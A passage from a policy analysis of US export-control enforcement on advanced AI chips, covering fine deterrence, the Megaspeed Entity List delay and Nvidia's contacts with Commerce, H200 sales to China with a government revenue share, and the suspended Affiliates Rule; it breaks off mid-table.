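In 2023 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry into the bureau's enforcement because American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. In a December 2024 report, its majority staff called enforcement "a shadow of what it should be", as quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *Senate Committee Releases Report Assessing Commerce's Enforcement of Export Controls*. They criticized the bureau's lack of money, its computer systems from 2006 and its reliance on chip companies to design their own compliance programs. They also found that officials had promised large fines but had not imposed them.

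The fines have since been imposed, and Congress has provided more money, although the bureau's analysts were still using spreadsheets at the time of the inspector general's review. There has also been some progress on compliance programs. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule with new vetting and reporting requirements for companies that manufacture and package advanced chips, and Miller & Chevalier confirms that it remains in effect.

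Under the EAR, a company "knows" of a violation if it is aware of a high probability that one will occur. A seller who ignores obvious warning signs could therefore face a serious penalty, but the Senate staff complained that the bureau had never brought a case on that theory. The bureau came closer in the Cadence settlement, where it alleged that the company had "reason to know" who its customer was and should have investigated further. That case was easier than one against a seller who had taken care not to look, however, because Cadence's lawyers had actually found the warning signs.

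### When a fine deters

The maximum civil fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, as confirmed by Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by the head of the bureau's enforcement unit. Suppose that a company sells $10 million of chips illegally and makes a 60 percent margin, or $6 million. If the bureau catches it, the fine is $20 million. With *p* as the chance of that happening, the company expects to gain:

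$6 million − *p* × $20 million

This is positive whenever *p* is below 30 percent. A company that cared only about money would therefore make the sale unless it thought the bureau had at least a 30 percent chance of catching it.

The threshold changes with the assumptions:

- If the government also takes the $6 million profit, it falls to about 23 percent.
- If the fine comes four years after the sale, as with Applied Materials, and the company can earn 10 percent a year on the money in the meantime, it rises to about 44 percent.
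- If the fine is only half the value of the goods, as with Andritz, no chance of detection is high enough. The company would pay $5 million and keep $1 million.
- If a smuggler buys chips at the list price and resells them in China for one and a half to two times as much, the margin is at most 33 to 50 percent of the resale price, and the threshold is 17 to 25 percent.

Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25 percent is close to several of these thresholds, but it includes diversion that only journalists discovered. The chance that the bureau both detects a sale and punishes it must therefore be lower.

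Violators risk more than a fine. The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years in prison, which may deter even a manager willing to risk the company's money. But sentences are often much shorter. One man who sent chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company got four months in prison and a $5,000 fine. Companies also pay for lawyers and audits, and the people responsible may lose their jobs.

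For most exporters, the worst penalty would be a denial order, which takes away the right to export. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* reports that the bureau gave the company a three-year denial order but suspended it. The order can take effect if the company breaks the settlement. About 90 percent of Applied Materials' revenue came from abroad at the time of the violations, so an active order would have come close to destroying a company that American chip policy depends on. Its managers presumably know that the bureau would hesitate to activate the order. The threat is much more believable against a small trading company, but such a company can close and reopen under another name.

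Peters told Congress that the fines are too low to deter violators, and compared them with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that the government can impose for illegal arms exports. The comparison matters only for small sales, because the fine for a large one can already reach twice its value, which is far more than $1.2 million. Congress may raise the limits anyway, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Based on the figures above, catching more violators and fining them sooner would probably deter at least as well as higher limits.

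The formula is hard to apply to safety conditions. In a 2024 rule on penalties, BIS quotes the statute as tying the fine to the transaction "that is the basis of the violation". Suppose the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur buys $100 million of chips and later skips a required test. If the chip sale counts as that transaction, the maximum fine is $200 million. If it does not, the maximum is about $374,000, which could well be less than the company saved by not testing.

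### Do the agents pay for themselves?

The Commerce Department asked for nearly $152 million to add 290 agents and 23 support specialists. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that new agents "make way, way more revenue for the United States" than they cost, Roll Call reported.

Lutnick was right about fiscal 2025. Peters told Congress that the enforcement unit received $87 million and produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, or about $3.20 for every dollar of funding. That includes the full Cadence fines and the helicopter forfeiture. Without those two cases, the return would have been about 40 cents. In calendar 2024, when penalties totaled $16 million, the unit can't have come close to covering its costs.

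The claim will also get harder to sustain as the unit grows. If Congress approves the $301 million requested for fiscal 2027, a threefold return would require about $900 million a year, or between three and four cases the size of Applied Materials. A tenfold return would require twelve such cases. There may be that many large violations to pursue, but new agents need training, and the largest cases have taken years.

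Even if the agents do pay for themselves, fine income is a poor measure of compliance, because the bureau would collect nothing if every exporter obeyed the rules. An office that has to justify its budget with fines will also prefer targets who can pay. It will favor cases against companies like Applied Materials, which is based in California and has billions of dollars in revenue, over cases against smugglers' shell companies, which may have no money or address by the time an agent arrives. And a company that hides a serious AI incident may owe very little, however much the public needed to know about it.

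A better argument for more agents is that the current ones can't keep up. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that they had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Peters had said in February that violators were exploiting the unit's small size by diverting more goods through more complicated networks. Officials asking for money have reason to say this, but they were also admitting that agents don't pursue some leads.

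### Less talk with exporters

At a closed meeting in March 2025, Kessler, the bureau's head, urged officials to limit their conversations with industry and said the bureau planned a big increase in enforcement against China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025). In September 2026, CSIS reported that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties were rising.

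In the bureau's favor, its exporter services office answered 35,516 phone calls and emails in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. These answers help exporters, especially small companies, but the increase could also mean that exporters were confused and had fewer other places to ask.

There is a case for keeping officials at some distance from exporters, because officials who work with exporters every day may come to see the rules as exporters do. Training also would not have stopped the men with the hair dryer, if the charges are true. But training might have helped Bosch, whose staff did not understand a new rule. Safety conditions would be even newer, and many of the violations in the first few years would probably come from companies that had misread them.

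## What happened in the Megaspeed case?

Megaspeed International is a data-center company in Singapore that rents out computing power for training AI models. It was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations but did not put it on the Entity List until November 23, 2026. The Treasury Secretary says several departments had wanted the listing for months. Prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed when the bureau listed it, and the company denies wrongdoing.

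### The investigation

The government gave its account in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted the next day. Commerce opened the case after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, the bureau's agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, though the two departments did not say when.

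Nvidia also knew of post-shipment checks on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified under oath on December 2, 2026. So within roughly a year the bureau had checked shipments, demanded the seller's records, visited the buyer and questioned its chief executive. That is a respectable pace for an agency that left some of its China checks open for over a year.

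The joint statement also says that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Teter testified that he ordered the block in October, and that Nvidia had not told the government it happened in June. He suggested that officials may have "read it in the reporting", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Teter said he was sure only of the October block, so he may have missed an earlier one. But if October was the first block, Nvidia could have kept selling for four months to a company that the bureau had just inspected. The departments would also have given the wrong date in a statement they issued to correct "inaccurate information".

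Teter blocked Megaspeed because it would not let Nvidia's staff inspect its sites in Malaysia properly. Megaspeed said the staff could not open crates because the Malaysian government was doing its own inspection. Teter said his team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

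Megaspeed might have been able to get around Nvidia's block by buying from a server maker that uses Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia does not automatically tell these companies when it stops selling to a customer. Until the rule of November 2026, a sale to Singapore or Malaysia did not normally need a license in practice. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have created a clear license requirement for every seller.

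### Nvidia's calls to the bureau

In the spring or summer of 2025, Teter learned that Nvidia executives, including Jensen Huang, had met a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singaporean investigation of Alice Huang. He understood that they wanted him to find out what was going on. According to his account in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), he talked to the lawyer and to Alice Huang, then raised the matter with Under Secretary Kessler, who directed him to the bureau's enforcement officials. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. Teter also told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with the bureau.

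Jensen Huang has since admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. This matters to the inquiry because House members want to know whether Nvidia approached the bureau as a favor to her, and Teter testified that one "must consider the possibility". American officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

How far Kessler approved of the approach is disputed. According to Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, the New York Times reported that Teter contacted investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Kessler had authorized it. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and, on hearing of it, told the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book". The two accounts differ little, because an under secretary who tells a company's lawyer which officials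 to see has more or less permitted the conversation, even without explicitly authorizing it.

Nvidia says it routinely talks to the bureau and other agencies to provide information and ask for guidance. It had good reason to do so here, because investigators had asked for its records. It is harder to justify asking about an investigation of a customer while reporting back to the customer's lawyer. If the officials had answered Teter's questions, Megaspeed could have learned what evidence the government had. According to Teter, they declined, and nobody has shown that Nvidia received anything confidential.

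Commerce then stopped its investigation, but accounts of the reason conflict. According to Axios, the Times reported that Kessler abruptly halted it after Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused it because prosecutors asked. The date of that request would help establish the cause. Nvidia's approach cannot have caused the pause if the request came before August 2025. If the request came later, the approach may have been the reason, though not necessarily a sinister one, since moving the case to prosecutors could have protected it from further calls.

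Nvidia and Kessler also worked together on license conditions. Around early 2026, according to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler sent him draft security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese buyers and collected their edits. At Kessler's request, he presented the buyers' position on a call between government departments. The buyers also asked to use two intermediaries that the committee describes as reported front companies.

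The committee did not identify any edit that the bureau accepted. Asking buyers whether they can meet a condition is sensible, but the seller should not collect their objections, because Nvidia earns more if the buyers find the terms easy. If the bureau drafted a testing requirement for AI models this way, the companies that had to pass the tests would negotiate them through a supplier that wanted their business.

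### The fight over the listing

Sources told Axios that in the fall of 2025, White House and intelligence officials began pressing Commerce Secretary Lutnick and his advisers to act against Megaspeed. The sources said Kessler heard repeated warnings in meetings of deputies and replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." In May 2026, Lutnick and other officials received an intelligence memo overseen by Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser. One source said it outlined the problems with Megaspeed.

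The same sources said that at a meeting in the White House Situation Room on November 5, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick reportedly said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson called this false and said the two men "had no such conversation", but that denial does not cover the wider disagreement.

On November 13, Bessent said publicly that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had favored the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Bessent is not a neutral witness, since he and Lutnick both wanted the Treasury job and have clashed over trade policy. But he spoke on the record about the positions of three other agencies, any of which could have contradicted him.

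His remark about the pen is puzzling, because Commerce has no formal veto. The committee that runs the Entity List adds companies by majority vote, according to the Federal Register. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Trade Representative has no seat. If all five members took part, Treasury, State and Defense could outvote Commerce. Without Treasury, State and Defense would need Energy's vote, and Bessent did not mention Energy.

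Bessent did not say whether the committee had ever voted. Perhaps nobody forced a vote, or Commerce delayed one or held back the rule afterward. A department that lost could have appealed as far as the President. If no department appealed, the others may have felt less strongly at the time than Bessent now suggests, or they may have expected the President to side with Lutnick. Either way, a majority vote was little use to them while Commerce, which chaired the committee, was reluctant.

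Former officials also blame Commerce. Stephen Wilcox, a former bureau employee, told Newsweek that it would be unusual for the department to disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter. He thinks the department should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began. That would have been early, since suspicious activity can have an innocent explanation. Other former employees told CBS News that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

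### The listing and the questions from Congress

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, 2026. On November 23, the day the company reinstated him, the bureau filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The bureau will now review applications for licenses to supply them with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

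The bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it made no finding that they had done so. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating Megaspeed. Megaspeed says that it follows American and local law, that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business.

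Members of both parties want to know why the listing took so long. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce and asked why it took a public scandal to get a response. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of resisting other agencies and suspending the investigation after Nvidia's outreach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked whether Nvidia had received confidential information, whether anyone in the department had objected to Kessler's involvement, and whether Lutnick had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia.

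Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. The White House says the President has complete confidence in him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. Depending on how he withheld it, this could also keep the bureau from getting the agents it has asked for.

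### Why did Commerce wait?

Thin staffing is the weakest explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. The bureau lost many experienced people in 2025 and 2026, which may have slowed the investigation. But the inspection and the interview were over by June 2025, and listing the company then required only a few senior officials and a short rule. Officials listed it within two weeks of Huang's resignation. Axios' sources also describe cabinet members and deputies discussing Megaspeed repeatedly. Staffing would be a better explanation if internal records showed that the file had sat unread, or that the bureau had lacked the people to prepare a case for the committee.

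The criminal investigation is a better explanation, at least for the pause. Prosecutors often want other agencies to stay out of a case while they gather evidence, and a public listing can warn a suspect. But Megaspeed already knew it was being investigated, because agents had interviewed its chief executive and Nvidia's lawyer had discussed the bureau's work with Megaspeed's lawyer. Commerce also listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open. A written request from prosecutors to delay the listing, and a second one withdrawing that request in November 2026, would do much to clear Lutnick and Kessler. The two departments did not mention such a request in their joint statement.

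Commerce may also have simply thought the evidence against Megaspeed was weak. Departments often differ on how much suspicion justifies blacklisting a company. A 2025 memo setting out those doubts would support this explanation, especially if the bureau could point to new evidence that changed its mind in November 2026. But Commerce gave no argument against listing Megaspeed earlier, either in its denials or in its joint statement with Justice.

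That leaves influence, which could have come from Nvidia or from the administration's dealings with China.

The evidence that Nvidia influenced the decision is circumstantial. Its lawyer had access to Kessler, and according to one press account, the investigation stopped after the lawyer used that access. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, says that Nvidia committed $5 million to the President's ballroom project in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later. Five weeks after that payment, the President announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Blumenthal wrote that this "bears every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme". But the sequence doesn't prove a bargain, and it concerns the H200 rather than Megaspeed.

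Nvidia also had less to gain from protecting Megaspeed over time. It had stopped selling to the company by October 2025, and Huang testified that Megaspeed was by then a small customer. A listing could still have embarrassed Nvidia. Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged one. If anything, the government's financial interest favors a listing, because it takes 25 percent of the H200 sales and gets nothing from smuggled chips. A message from Nvidia asking officials to hold off, or an investigator's testimony that superiors had ordered a stop on Nvidia's behalf, would make the allegation much stronger.

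There is more evidence that Commerce was trying not to provoke China. Axios' sources said that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared they would escalate the trade war. These sources are anonymous and some evidently dislike Lutnick, but the record of listings fits their account. The bureau last added companies to the Entity List in a rule published on October 9, 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). It then added no names for more than 13 months, although it had added hundreds in 2023.

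The bureau stopped blacklisting companies altogether, which a special favor to Nvidia would not explain. Axios also cites a report that the government had held off blacklisting more than 100 firms it considered security risks. The November timing is consistent with a diplomatic motive too. The President and Lutnick were due in China for a summit in the week of November 16, and the bureau filed the Megaspeed rule the following Monday. But the scandal was two weeks old by then, so we can't tell from the timing whether the bureau chose the date because of diplomacy or embarrassment.

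The most likely explanation is therefore that Lutnick held back listings in general to protect the trade truce, and that the scandal made it too damaging to leave Megaspeed off the list. Nvidia's approach may also have affected the investigation, but this is unproven. A president may reasonably value a truce over a listing, but if that was the policy, the Treasury Secretary and the national security adviser either did not know about it or did not accept it.

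### Willingness to act against a favored firm

The third test is whether the bureau will penalize a favored firm or country. In the Megaspeed case, the bureau's agents had mixed results on this test and the officials above them did poorly. The agents demanded records from Nvidia, questioned the head of a large Nvidia customer and, by Teter's own account, declined to discuss the case with him. The listing came 17 months after the agents visited Megaspeed.

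The legal obstacles were about as low as they get, because the committee did not have to prove a violation. A safety violation would usually be harder to act on. If agents found that a large American AI company had skipped a required test, its lawyers would argue that the company's own test was just as good, and the same secretary would have to approve the penalty. Unless someone outside the department could force a decision, the department might not act until an accident or press coverage made the case urgent.

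But Megaspeed is a foreign customer, and the bureau has fined large American companies such as Applied Materials. The public also knows about Megaspeed largely because of the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with its former chief executive, so it is unknown how many similar cases moved quickly or are still waiting. One case under one secretary is also not enough to distinguish the department's habits from his own choices. State and Defense favored the listing, but neither would have been held accountable for the trade talks if China had retaliated.

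## Do sales goals shape what the bureau controls?

The desire to increase sales has shaped some of the bureau's biggest decisions, but in 2025 and 2026 that pressure came mostly from the White House. The administration let Nvidia sell China chips that the bureau had normally refused to license, and it suspended a major rule as part of a trade truce. Over the same two years, the bureau kept ordinary exporters waiting for months and fined the American company Applied Materials $252 million, the second-largest penalty in the bureau's history. This suggests that the bureau was not simply trying to please industry.

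A decision may favor a seller because companies won officials over, because a president gave up a control to get something from another government, or because the government wanted a cut of the sale. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, since each ends with a company selling something it couldn't sell before, but they should leave different patterns.

If industry influence were the main cause, the bureau would loosen controls wherever exporters complained. It would also speed up routine licenses, which matter to far more companies than chips for China do. If trade bargaining were the main cause, controls would loosen or tighten as talks went well or badly, often on dates that matched another government's concessions. If revenue were the main cause, the bureau would favor the sales that bring in money and leave the rest in the queue. A bureau guided only by security would tighten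 controls as evidence of diversion grew, and would not change them because of a summit or a payment.

### The program to export American AI

Selling American AI abroad became official policy in July 2025. In its AI Action Plan, quoted by Miller & Chevalier, the administration proposed "exporting its full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The President issued an executive order that month, and in October the International Trade Administration announced that Commerce was implementing an American AI Exports Program. Commerce Secretary Lutnick is therefore responsible for both a program to sell American chips abroad and the bureau that controls their export.

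The program could influence licensing without anyone giving an order. Timura and Toussaint suggest that exporters may obtain "previously unavailable authorizations" by presenting a sale as part of the program. They advise exporters professionally, so they presumably know something about what persuades the bureau, but they don't name a license that anyone obtained this way.

The Action Plan is weaker evidence that sales goals distort controls than it looks. The administration also used it to call for stricter enforcement against chip diversion and for closing loopholes in the controls on parts of chipmaking machines, and the bureau included these measures in its plans for 2026. Exporting widely also has a security rationale, since a country that fills its data centers with American chips has less reason to buy Huawei's. That argument works for Brazil or Japan but is harder to make for China.

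Some decisions outside AI fit the promotion theory better. In September 2025 the bureau dropped its presumption of denial for civilian firearms going to 36 "high-risk" countries, although GAO had found seven months earlier that monitoring of such exports was inadequate. In January 2026 it eased controls on some civil drones to carry out an executive order called *Unleashing American Drone Dominance*. Neither change seems to have been part of a deal with China or to have brought the government a fee. The most likely explanation is that gun and drone makers wanted to sell more and the administration agreed. But the drone change began with the President, and a new administration friendly to gun makers would probably have reversed its predecessor's firearms rule whichever department was in charge of it.

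### Chips for China

In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. The administration later reversed itself, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". In December the President also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

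According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House members on December 1, 2026, that the President opened the negotiation at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and the President decided on 25. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and said that Nvidia had left behind a market worth about $100 billion a year. He also said the company would pay 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips if the government asked. Although Huang repeatedly told the members that he could not recall other important details, he had little reason to invent an account that makes the license look like something he bought.

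The Bureau of Industry and Security then wrote the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which was published on January 15 and replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. An applicant must show that the sale won't reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

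The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, quotes the President as saying the policy would "support American jobs" and "benefit American taxpayers". Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He has a point, because a control on one chip loses some of its value once better chips exist.

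But the fee doesn't fit that defense. The government had no security reason to charge for H200 sales if they were safe, and if they were dangerous, paying the Treasury did not make the chips less useful to China's army. At most, buyers would order fewer chips if Nvidia passed the fee on to them.

Companies asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. About 580,000 of the chips were Nvidia's and 300,000 were AMD's. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, used a power under ECRA to publish the licensing records, which the government normally keeps confidential.

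EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks the approvals down by buyer. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia. AMD's approvals came in four blocks of exactly 75,000, including one each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated number suggests that the bureau capped how many chips each seller could sell to each buyer, which is at least some restraint.

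Still, the bureau's licensing side approved 879,000 chips for China in six months, which is probably more computing power than smugglers had gotten past the bureau's agents in several years. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling through the end of 2025 was the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, and an H200 is at least as powerful as an H100.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. But according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after the bureau had cleared their licenses, so the bureau was not ignoring the designation in those cases.

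Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The average wait for all exporters was two months in fiscal 2025, so if the account is right, Nvidia's applications got unusual attention. That could reflect Nvidia's influence on the bureau, but the President had just announced the sales, so Kessler would have hurried them anyway.

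The approvals have led to few exports so far. The released records, dated May 11, 2026, mark them "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A month later Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from the country, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, and by November it said it had stopped shipping the chip there. The government has presumably collected little money, though the prospect of money may still have influenced the decision.

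### Is the payment legal?

ECRA does not let the government charge exporters a fee for processing their license applications, and the 15 percent deal of August 2025 resembled such a fee. Several former officials questioned the deal's legality in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The legal-affairs site Lawfare argued that the deal broke the law, because the President's statements suggested that the companies would not have received the licenses without paying.

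A bureau official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not include the deal as a condition. This might help the government argue that the payment was separate from the license, but it also means the most important term of the sale was missing from the document that the other departments, Congress or a court would consult.

The administration found a sturdier method for the H200, an import tariff. The chips come from factories in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but the January rule requires testing in the United States. They therefore have to enter the country first, and the government then charges a 25 percent tariff under Section 232, the Congressional Research Service explains. The tariff applies to certain advanced chips that the importer intends for customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations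 Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

An import tariff is formally a tax on imports, not a license fee, and it may also avoid the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. But Nvidia owes it on these chips only because a license condition requires them to come to the United States, so a court that put substance over form could still call it a fee.

Someone would have to sue before a court could rule on the 2025 deal. Nvidia agreed to pay, and ECRA leaves little room for courts to review licensing. Lawfare suggested that several other parties could claim an injury, including rival chipmakers, AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers, and American customers whose chips arrive late.

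The testing requirement is an awkward precedent for safety conditions. The bureau presented it as a check on the chips' performance and security, but it also makes the tariff possible. Foreign companies may reasonably question the purpose of the next test the US government asks for.

### A rule suspended for a truce

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of trade bargaining. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, and it took effect on one day's notice in September 2025. The data firm WireScreen counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities.

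The rule lasted about six weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its suspension in a television interview on October 30 (ArentFox Schiff 2025), and the White House confirmed it two days later. The bureau, which had written the rule, published its own notice more than a week after the interview.

The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027, and gave no reason in its discussion of the background. But China's commerce ministry gave a reason when it extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities on November 9, also for two months. It said the extension was part of carrying out what the two countries had agreed in their latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export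 controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

American exporters had their own reasons to dislike the Affiliates Rule, since they had to find out who owned each customer, which was especially hard for small companies. Industry influence could therefore explain the suspension, but it wouldn't explain why the bureau adopted the rule or why the two governments chose the same two months.

Trading a control for something more valuable can be sensible. ECRA lists foreign policy among its purposes, and American weapons makers need the rare earth magnets that China was holding back. But China has now learned from the trade that retaliation works. A safety condition could also be traded away if the country subject to it supplied something that American factories needed.

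### Where the bureau got tougher

Exporters' complaints are the best evidence against the theory that sales goals shape what the bureau controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association told Commerce that licensing delays "undermine U.S. competitiveness and run counter to the administration's goals", as quoted by Transport Topics. The bureau held up billions of dollars of exports, some of them to American allies, which an agency devoted to sales would not have done.

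Yet the delays don't rule out favors for particular companies. When industry complained, Kessler told companies to call him to get a license approved, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The longer the queue, the more a company gains from being able to make that call. Nvidia's general counsel could reach Kessler, but a small maker of laboratory equipment probably couldn't. The large fines are stronger evidence against favoritism, because Applied Materials is a big company that can reach officials in Washington. But the fines could also reflect an interest in revenue, since Lutnick has argued for hiring agents by saying they bring in more money than they cost.

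The November 2026 rule tightened controls the most. Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm also calls the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable". Both the deadline and the claims threaten companies that buy a lot of American chips.

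The bureau gets only limited credit for that rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it when the diversion of chips to China was already drawing worldwide attention, and the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. So the rule is good evidence that the government as a whole was willing to restrict sales, but it doesn't show what Commerce would have done alone. The rule also mostly exempts buyers in the five newly restricted countries if their parent companies are American. That protects American cloud companies' business, though such buyers may also be easier to supervise.

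In the same rule, the government made it harder for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to show that an order doesn't need a license. Huawei had once used a shell company to order possibly millions of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. The bureau's safeguard against a repeat relied on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026) that the bureau opened a loophole for foundries when it stopped enforcing that requirement.

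Sales goals are a poor explanation for the foundry loophole, and neglect is a more likely one. Huawei sells its own AI chips, so Nvidia gains nothing when Huawei gets chips made in Taiwan. In May 2026 the bureau had also reminded exporters that older license requirements still covered companies headquartered in China, according to Miller & Chevalier. That reminder makes it less likely that officials were quietly trying to open the market.

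### What does an 85 percent approval rate mean?

In fiscal 2023 the bureau approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications. Critics in Congress often cite its approval rate as a sign of capture, meaning that a regulator has come to serve the companies it regulates.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that sales goals shape the bureau's decisions, because exporters seldom apply for licenses they expect the bureau to refuse. Suppose companies want to make 1,000 sales, 200 of them dangerous. If a strict bureau always refuses the dangerous ones, companies will stop applying for them, and the bureau will approve nearly all of the remaining 800. A captured bureau will receive all 1,000 applications and approve nearly all of them. Both will have approval rates close to 100 percent, but the captured bureau will have allowed nearly 200 dangerous sales and the strict one almost none.

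The history of licensing supports this reply. In 1978, when the government denied hardly any applications, the main complaint was that controls were hurting exports. The other 15 percent also includes some applications that the bureau sends back because the sale needs no license, as well as denials.

Defenders also point out that Defense, State and Energy can review any application. That makes it harder for a captured bureau to approve a dangerous sale unnoticed. But reviewers have sometimes lacked the bureau's file on the buyer, and a bureau official can overrule them at the first stage of a dispute. A sale may then go through because the department that objected did not think the case was worth appealing.

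The House records on China are more useful because they cover one kind of product going to one country. The bureau had approved about 26 percent of the chips that companies asked to send. That figure isn't comparable with the 85 percent, since it counts chips rather than applications and some of the other requests may still have been under review. The bureau's earlier presumption that it would deny such applications is more telling. The H200 had not become less useful to the Chinese military since then, so the approvals followed from the President's change of policy.

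A better test of capture would be how often the bureau approves a license over another department's objection, and whether it does so more often when the sale is large. The bureau could publish those numbers without naming any company.

### Which of these problems would moving the bureau solve?

For most of the important decisions, the push came from outside Commerce:

| Decision | Who drove it | Pressure that fits best |
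|---|---|---|
| H20 and H200 sales to China | The President, in talks with Huang | Revenue and trade bargaining |
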